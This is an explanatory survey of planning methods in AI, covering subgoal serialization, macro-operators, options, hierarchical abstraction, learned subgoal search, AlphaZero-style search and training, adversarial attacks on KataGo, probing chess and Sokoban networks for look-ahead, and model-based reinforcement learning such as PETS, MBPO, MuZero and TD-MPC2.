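The shortest plan begins with a move that serves the first subgoal, then achieves the second, then completes the first. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this plan, even though its model is exact and it solves each subgoal perfectly.

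In the 1970s, researchers wrote planners that could handle such cases. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER treated the subgoals as independent and then repaired the conflicts. Later planners reordered the actions for different subgoals within a single plan. Korf notes that these methods work only if the subgoals are roughly independent.

He also points out that the anomaly comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks. If the planner adds the subgoal "C on the table" and achieves it first, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything. The same method works for any tower.

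### Subgoals that no order can save

Rubik's Cube is a harder case because every published method Korf knew of moves pieces that are already in place in order to place the others. Counting the pieces in place also doesn't show how close the cube is to being solved. Korf tested this on the smaller $2 \times 2 \times 2$ cube by computing the true distance to the solution from each of its roughly 3.7 million states. The average was 8.76 moves. He then tried four plausible ways of estimating the distance, such as counting correctly placed pieces. None of them picked out states even one move closer than average, and the states that looked nearly solved were further away than most.

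Korf solved this by searching for *macro-operators*, or macros, which are sequences of moves that the planner treats as a single action. A useful macro may disturb pieces that are already in place, but by the end it puts them all back and places one more. With the right set of macros, the subgoals become serializable.

The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a $3 \times 3$ frame with one empty square, shows why this saves so much. The empty square can be in any of nine places, the first tile in any of the remaining eight, and so on. The positions of the last two tiles are determined by the rest. That gives $9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 181{,}440$ states. But the planner places one piece at a time and needs one macro for each wrong place that piece could be in, which comes to only $8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35$ macros. For the full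 Rubik's Cube, 238 macros are enough.

Finding all the macros takes about as long as solving one instance of the puzzle without them, and later instances need no search. However, the solutions are longer than necessary. On the small cube they average 27 moves, about three times the shortest possible length. Korf proves that a solution is never longer than the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals.

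The method also requires that a move's effect on a piece depend only on the positions of that piece and the pieces already placed. Otherwise a macro that worked in one state might fail in another, and the planner would need a separate macro for each arrangement of the pieces not yet placed.

### Options

A macro is a fixed sequence of actions, so it goes wrong if one of them has an unexpected result. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a more flexible version for reinforcement learning, called an *option*. An option consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For the can-collecting robot, "go to the charger" could be an option that can start anywhere in the office and ends when the robot has docked. If someone has left a chair in the way, the policy steers the robot around it.

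To plan with options, the agent needs a model of where each option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. Suppose the trip to the charger takes 20 steps and the discount rate is 0.99. The planner treats the trip as one decision and multiplies the value of what follows by $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. Five such trips take 100 steps but only five decisions. If the agent learns the option's model directly from real trips, it also avoids chaining one-step predictions into a long rollout, much as Asadi and colleagues' multi-step model does.

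A planner that must run each option to completion may miss a better plan that stops one partway through. A single action is an option that ends after one step, so the planner can include every action as an option without ruling out any plan. But it then has more choices at every decision, which may remove much of the saving in search.

### Planning without the details

Macros and options group actions together, whereas *abstraction* leaves out part of the problem, typically by ignoring some preconditions. The planner first finds an abstract plan, then *refines* it by inserting the actions needed to meet the preconditions it ignored. People do this when they choose the cities for a trip before looking up trains.

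Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, treat refinement as filling a gap for each action in the abstract plan. Suppose there are ten possible actions and filling each gap takes four of them. Finding an abstract plan of four actions means checking up to $10^4$ sequences, and filling its four gaps means checking up to $4 \times 10^4$ more. The planner therefore finds a 16-step plan by checking at most 50,000 sequences instead of $10^{16}$. With another level of detail, it finds a 64-step plan by checking at most 210,000. The work grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. Montgomery and Durfee, in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, trace this result to Korf's 1987 analysis and to later work by Craig Knoblock.

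The arithmetic holds only if the planner can fill each gap separately. If two gaps interact, it has to search for all eight actions together, trying up to $10^8$ sequences. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* concludes that the necessary assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

An abstract plan may also be impossible to carry out. Suppose a robot has to get into a room with two doors, and its abstract model ignores locks. The abstract plan uses the nearer door, which is locked. If the key is in the kitchen, the planner can refine the plan by adding a trip to fetch it. If the key is inside the room, no refinement will work, and the planner has to *backtrack* to the abstract level and try the other door.

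The amount of work spent on backtracking depends on the probability that an abstract plan can be refined. Bacchus and Yang found that search takes little work if this probability is close to 1, because the planner rarely has to backtrack, or close to 0, because bad plans fail at the next level, before the planner has put much work into them. In between, a plan may be refined several times before it fails, and the planner can do more work than it would without abstraction. Bacchus and Yang's program Highpoint is meant to avoid this by sampling how often plans can be refined and using the results to choose which details to ignore first.

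Abstraction can do much more harm than that, even if every abstract plan can be refined. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, construct a problem that amounts to a column of paired switches. All the switches are initially off, and the goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair. The agent can always flip either switch in the bottom pair. In every other pair, it can flip the left switch only while both switches in the pair below are off, and the right switch only while both are on.

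The efficient plan turns on the top left switch while the pair below is still off, then turns on the pair below, and finally turns on the top right switch. A planner that starts with the right switch has to turn on the pair below, turn on the right switch, turn off the pair below, and then turn on the left switch. It faces the same problem in every pair, so the number of moves roughly doubles with each added pair. With ten pairs, the efficient plan takes 20 moves and the other takes 2,046.

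The plan found depends on which switch in each pair the planner considers at the more abstract level, where the two look equally good. Highpoint can't distinguish them either, because refinement always succeeds. An ordinary planner that uses a standard heuristic and no abstraction solves the problem easily.

### Learning where the subgoals are

All these methods need a source of subgoals. More recent programs learn them from examples of solved problems. *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin, 2023) tested one such approach. A neural network takes a state and generates subgoals, which are other states several moves ahead. The program searches among these subgoals, using a learned estimate of the distance to the goal.

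The network may never propose a subgoal that leads to the solution. Kujanpää and colleagues therefore let the program consider every individual move as well as the proposed subgoals, which they call *complete subgoal search*. If the model is exact and a solution exists, this search will eventually find it.

They compared three kinds of search in four puzzles with exact rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The sliding-tile puzzle is a 24-tile version of the Eight Puzzle. In Box-World, the player opens coloured locks to reach a gem, and using the wrong key can lead to a dead end. The fourth puzzle is to visit a set of cities and return to the start. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved within a limited number of *expansions*. In each expansion, the search picks a state and generates the states that can follow it.

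| Puzzle | Expansions | Single moves only | Subgoals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 50 | 0.2 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| Sokoban | 200 | 16.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
| Sokoban | No limit | 100 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Sliding tiles | 50 | 0 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Sliding tiles | 200 | 0 | 86.3 | 93.8 |
| Sliding tiles | No limit | 100 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Box-World | 5 | 0 | 86.3 | 89.7 |
| Box-World | No limit | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
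| City tour | 50 | 0 | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| City tour | No limit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Counting expansions favors subgoal search, because one subgoal can cover many moves. But Kujanpää and colleagues also measured running time and the number of simulated moves, and complete search generally did better on those too.

Adding single moves to the subgoals solved puzzles that subgoals alone couldn't. It also reduced the average number of expansions from 109 to 96 on the sliding-tile puzzles that both methods solved. The quality of the subgoals also matters a great deal. AdaSubS, an earlier program that learns its subgoals differently, solved 91% of the Sokoban puzzles but none of the sliding-tile puzzles, even with unlimited expansions.

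Learned subgoals are also less reliable when new problems differ from those used in training. When Kujanpää and colleagues added another misleading key to Box-World and made the dead ends longer, the share of puzzles that subgoals alone could solve fell from over 99% to about 66%. Complete search still solved every puzzle.

The program's guarantee may be of little use on a hard problem. The program multiplies the priority of each single move by a small number $\varepsilon$, so it mostly follows the subgoals. If the subgoals are useless and the solution takes $N$ single moves, the upper limit on the search grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten moves, that factor is $10^{30}$. The program did well on the altered Box-World because its subgoals were still good most of the time. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ worked better there.

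The guarantee also disappears if the program has to learn the rules, since its model may predict impossible moves. Complete search with learned rules still solved every test puzzle in Sokoban, sliding tiles and the city tour. Kujanpää and colleagues left Box-World out of this test because learning its rules had already proved difficult for the subgoal method.

### When a domain divides

Simon, one of the inventors of means-ends analysis, explained in 1962 that a system is easy to divide when the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. He called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends only on their combined effect.

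A planner can search the parts of a problem separately, even if they interact, as long as each part's results depend on only a little information about the others. Suppose two delivery teams share a loading bay and each has 10,000 possible plans. If each team's results depend only on which of ten hours the other team uses the bay, a planner can evaluate every plan under each of the ten conditions and then match the two schedules, which takes 200,000 evaluations. If the results depend on every detail of the other team's plan, the planner has to consider $10^8$ combinations.

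The world model also has to divide into parts that can be predicted separately. Simon's example was a building in which heat flows quickly within rooms and slowly between them. If two rooms differ by 10°C and each room's temperature moves 1% of the way towards the other's every hour, a model of one room that ignores the other is wrong by 0.1°C after an hour, about 1.9°C after a day and about 4.8°C after a week. A planner that controls the heating an hour ahead can therefore treat the room as a separate problem, while one that plans a week ahead needs the neighbouring room's temperature, but not the position of its radiators.

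## Experiments in games whose rules are known exactly

When a chess or Go program that has the exact rules plays badly, the cause is how it evaluates positions or how it searches. Researchers can switch the search off and measure how much weaker the program becomes.

Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo ratings, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Ratings from separate groups of players aren't comparable.

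### Deep Blue, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used minimax search and handwritten rules for evaluating positions. Such programs usually save time with *alpha–beta pruning*, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose one move guarantees a level position, and the first reply examined to another move wins a rook for the opponent. The program can reject the second move without examining the other replies to it.

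Two decades later, the company DeepMind replaced the handwritten evaluation with neural networks. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Each has a *policy network*, which gives every legal move a probability, and a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a position. Before each move, the program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search.

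In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design.

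| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Playing with the value network alone involves a little planning, because the program applies the rules to each legal move and compares the resulting positions. A fuller search added another 478 rating points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. With rating gaps that large, either program should score over 90% against its own value network.

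The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that on 19 April 2026 the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, but its search is still largely classical.

### How search trains the network that guides it

AlphaZero's search uses a variant of the upper confidence bound described earlier. In its simplest form, the program tries the move with the largest value of

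$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives to the move. After 100 visits to a position, with $c = 1$, an untried move with a probability of 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.5. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.01, so the program may never search it.

The results of the search then become training data for the network:

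1. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move.
2. It adjusts the policy network so that the probabilities come closer to the share of simulations that the search gave each move.
3. It adjusts the value network to predict the winner more accurately.
4. It plays the next games with the adjusted network.

Suppose the policy network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and uses 60% of its simulations on it. Training raises the probability of that move and of similar moves in other positions. The next search starts with the sacrifice and can use its simulations on the moves that follow.

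Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the network and search together play better than the network alone, so the network can learn from their games. This training can start with a random network and reach superhuman play without any human games. It depends on exact rules because the network would learn any errors in the simulated moves. The program also learns only from positions that arise in self-play, which matters in Go.

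### Exchanging training for search

If a network learns from search results, more training should reduce the need for search. Jones measured how much search additional training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved versions of them at different stages of training. He then tested some of these versions on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

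With ten times as much computation in training, the same playing strength required about one-fifteenth as much computation in search. This relationship held until the search was reduced to a single position.

Whether extra training is worth the reduction in search depends on how often the program will be used. At Jones's rate, training ten times as much lowers total compute once the program would otherwise have used about ten times its original training compute on search. A program that will play millions of games should therefore be trained more, while one that will play a few important games should search more.

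Jones was surprised that search and training could replace each other so easily, because he had expected search to need much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. Playing strength might therefore come from sampling more strategies and picking the best, but he accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

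Hex on a small board is a special case because the best networks matched perfect play. The exchange rate between training and search could be different in a game where no player comes close to perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these gains do not measure how much search the extra training replaces.

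### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without any explicit search. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Each estimate took up to 50 milliseconds, so a single machine would need up to about 24 years to compute them all.

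The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. The model scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that wasn't in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with search.

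It did much worse against other programs, with a rating of 2,299. In the tournament, it finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, a gap that implies an expected score of less than 10% against that version. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, either.

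Playing on matters because the network has trouble finishing games. When several moves all look certain to win, it may switch between plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish evaluated the position as won too, it chose among the five. The network also can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw, because its input doesn't include earlier positions. The researchers added a separate check for this.

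These results are evidence that a network can learn much of what a search would find. They don't show that search is unnecessary, because a program that searches produced every training example. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later network that also learned from Stockfish and plays without search.

### When the evaluation is wrong

Even an enormous search with exact rules can evaluate a position wrongly. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored the position at +7 in its own favour. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but the game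 ended in a draw. Searching further didn't help because the extra positions were also part of the fortress, and Stockfish evaluated those wrongly too.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, deliberately looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses AlphaZero's method. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

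In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo could usually have saved the ring, but its network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
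|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two results are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. Even so, more search clearly reduced the losses, though it did not come close to eliminating them.

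The adversary is weak at Go in general and loses to human amateurs, who don't fall for its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which should make victory virtually certain for a professional who receives it.

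In this case an opponent searched for the exploit, whereas Turner and Baker worry that a planner's own search will find plans that exploit its evaluator. KataGo had played a huge number of games against itself without correcting the mistake, presumably because neither side could exploit it.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

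Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods to represent the whole board, with a vision transformer. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence. All results in the table are for programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

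| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Each of these adversaries used some version of the ring. Humans find these versions similar and equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned about one didn't reliably carry over to the next.

Searching more positions helped against some attacks more than others. One adversary won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training when that program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another adversary used a different attack to beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recovering.

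Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Because the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its flaws. By mid-2024, none of the defences they had tried could withstand a newly trained adversary.

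### Looking for look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays well without an explicit search may have learned to do something like search internally. Richens and colleagues' theorem can't settle whether it has, because the theorem shows only that a world model can be recovered from a capable agent's choices. Researchers have therefore examined the *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

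Researchers can *probe* a network by training a simple classifier to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. Researchers can also *intervene* by changing some activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela's policy network. This version has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could see where on the board information was stored. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker one didn't.

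In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook's move before it chooses the knight's. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original puzzle.

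Copying the activations for the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in this example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the solution, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move, such as the rook's move to h4, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

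In his post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. The experiments found information about one future line of play, but they didn't test whether the network compares several. It might examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line looks bad. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the network recognises patterns several moves long. It might have learned, for example, that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. Such a pattern could include the rook's move, so the experiments don't completely rule out this explanation.

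The puzzles were also unusually favourable for finding look-ahead, because each had a single best line and was included only if Leela got it right. The results therefore don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues don't know in detail how it looks ahead.

Later work partly answers the question about several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position. But looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network ends up giving the correct move little probability, and concludes that learned habits can override the look-ahead.

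### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The evidence for planning is more direct in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from reward alone, with no explicit world model or search procedure. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of agent in 2019. It plays Sokoban well and solves more puzzles when it has extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it might be planning.

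Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

These routes grew while the agent was computing, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some puzzles, a longer route that worked replaced a short one that didn't. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate on average, which is consistent with the agent using the time to improve its plan.

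To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's activations so that the plan left out the short route and started along the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made random alterations of about the same size.

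| What the researchers redirected | Success, planned alteration | Success, random alteration |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the last of the agent's three layers. Alterations to the first layer redirected boxes only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random alterations. The results for random alterations varied a lot, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the effect in the last layer is large.

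Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Their evidence is strongest for forming plans and acting on them. For evaluation, they mostly rely on examples in which the agent appears to drop a bad route, and it's hard to tell from these how it compares routes.

Sokoban also suits this kind of agent. The agent's memory has the same grid layout as the board, and the agent repeats its computation three times before each move. The researchers found some signs of planning in an agent with a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Together with the chess results, their work makes it less likely that capable networks rely only on simple heuristics. It doesn't show that such networks must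 plan, and both chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead unusually strongly.

### What games leave out

Exact rules keep prediction errors from compounding, so deeper search may help more in games than it would elsewhere. The Go program KataGo can examine 10 million possible futures before it places a stone, using only computing time. A company considering a price rise has no simulator that reliably predicts how its customers will react, and it can't test the rise that many times.

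The rules of a game also determine who wins, so a faulty evaluation can lead to a loss that the value network can learn from. People who plan a career or a public policy often disagree about what counts as success, and may never find out how the alternatives would have gone. The rules of chess also don't change during a game, so these experiments can't show how quickly a planner would detect that its model was outdated.

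## Experiments with models learned from experience

Agents rarely have exact rules to search with, so most have to estimate a model from their own experience. The estimate is usually least accurate in situations they have seldom met, and a search for the highest predicted value can easily end up in those situations. The methods below limit the effect of these errors in different ways. The records set by methods from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, but newer systems reuse parts of those methods.

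Researchers usually compare these agents with *model-free* methods, which learn a policy or value function from experience without predicting future states. They measure the final score and how many steps in the environment an agent needs to reach it, which matters because a physical robot can't practise millions of times. Most tests use simulators whose rules the agent doesn't know.

### Ensembles of models

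A neural network with little training data can make a confident prediction about a state unlike any it has seen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) therefore trained an *ensemble* of five networks, each on a separate random resample of the agent's data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and are less likely to agree elsewhere, so disagreement indicates that a prediction is unreliable. Each network also predicts a range of next states instead of a single one, which separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty that more data can remove.

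Their program, PETS, chooses each action in four steps:

1. It draws candidate sequences of actions at random.
2. It simulates each candidate 20 times, using the different networks, and averages the total reward.
3. It draws new candidates that resemble the best ones and compares those, several times over.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then replans.

PETS scores a plan by averaging its networks' predictions, with no penalty when they disagree. Suppose one network mistakenly values a plan at 100, while the other four correctly value it at 10. The average is 28, so the plan still scores higher than one correctly valued at 20. Averaging weakens the optimizer's curse without removing it, and it doesn't help with a mistake that all five networks share.

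Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, run as fast as possible. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as many real steps as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard model-free method, and 1/125 as many as another, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It reached PPO's final performance in under 100 trials on every task. However, the learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, so any later decline would not appear.

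They also changed the model while keeping the rest of the program the same. Ensembles of networks that predict ranges did best on every task except the pole, and a single network that predicts one outcome did worst. How the program simulated uncertainty along a rollout mattered much less. This experiment is better evidence that the model matters than the comparison with PPO, because PPO differs from the program in almost every respect.

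### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used a similar ensemble for background planning. Their program, MBPO, picks states at random from its stored experience, simulates a few steps from each with its current policy, and uses the results to train that policy with SAC. Dyna-Q, the maze program described earlier, does much the same with one-step rollouts. Starting from real states lets the agent learn about late stages of a task without simulating everything that leads up to them.

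Their theory weighs two sources of error. The stored states come from an older policy, so they may not be the ones the current policy would reach. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, measured as half the L1 distance. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's average error, in the same units, on the states that the current policy visits. If $\eta$ is the policy's true value and $\eta_k$ is its value according to rollouts of $k$ steps, their bound simplifies to

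$$\eta \;\ge\; \eta_k - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Adding a step to a rollout of $k$ steps lowers the $\varepsilon_\pi$ term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the $\varepsilon_m$ term by $\varepsilon_m/(1-\gamma)$, so the extra step helps only if $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_m = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\varepsilon_m$ is above 0.1, the agent does best without the model.

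An earlier version of the bound always gave that answer. It used the model's error on the old policy's states and assumed that the error could grow by $2\varepsilon_\pi$ under the new policy, so each simulated step added more error to the bound than it removed. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast the error grows. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and tested the model on the later versions. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data. The theorem justifies using the model only when combined with this measurement. The bound is also too loose to be informative in the example with 11 steps and $R_{\max} = 1$, where it allows a shortfall of nearly 2,000 although no agent could get a return above 100.

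The experiments make a stronger case for short rollouts. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well even though they were still reasonably accurate, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

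A few steps are probably enough because even one simulated step adds the result of the current policy's action in a real state, which the stored data lack. The learned value function then estimates the later rewards, so longer rollouts add less new information but still add error.

MBPO also trains its policy many more times per real step than SAC normally does, which could have explained why it learns faster. Janner and colleagues checked this by training SAC just as often per real step, and it learned only slightly faster than usual. They also found little sign that the policy exploited the model's mistakes. Predicted and real rewards matched closely on Hopper, and over all the tasks the predictions tended to be too low, whereas the optimizer's curse would make them too high.

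With its learned model, MBPO needed less experience than SAC, but the two reached about the same final performance.

### A hidden state for search

PETS and MBPO predict the whole next state, which is practical when a state consists of joint angles and speeds. But a video game's screen has thousands of pixels, and most of them don't affect which action is best. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that doesn't predict pixels or board positions.

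MuZero turns its recent observations into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. One network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another estimates the policy and value from any hidden state. Monte Carlo tree search then works as in AlphaZero, with hidden states in place of real positions.

In training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the model the next five actions. It adjusts all the networks together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match how the game went, and the policies match the search's choices. The hidden states don't have to resemble the screen, because the model only has to be value equivalent and can get irrelevant details wrong. The model also trains on hidden states it produced itself, since these are the inputs it will receive in a rollout.

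Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat R2D2, the best model-free method at the time, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, compared with about 19 times for R2D2. When training was limited to far less experience, 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero had a median of 7.3 times the human score, compared with 4.3 times for the best model-free rival.

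MuZero's main Atari result still took 20 billion frames of practice in the real games, or over ten years of play at 60 frames a second. Its model also predicted a single result for each action, so it could not represent chance events. Longer searches helped it much less in Atari than in Go, possibly because its Atari model was less accurate.

### Three steps and a value function

MuZero's tree search suits games with a limited list of actions, but a simulated dog with 38 continuous controls has infinitely many possible actions. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combines a hidden state with a search over action sequences like the one in PETS. Its model predicts the next hidden state, the reward and the value, but does not reconstruct the observation.

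Before each action, TD-MPC2 compares 512 sequences of three actions, of which a learned policy suggests 24. It improves them over six rounds, or eight for robots with many controls. It scores a sequence by

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \gamma^2\,\hat r_2 + \gamma^3\,\hat Q,$$

where the $\hat r$ are predicted rewards and $\hat Q$ is the learned estimate of everything that comes later. If the reward is the same at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards make up only 3% of the total. Errors in the model have little time to compound, but the choice depends heavily on the value function.

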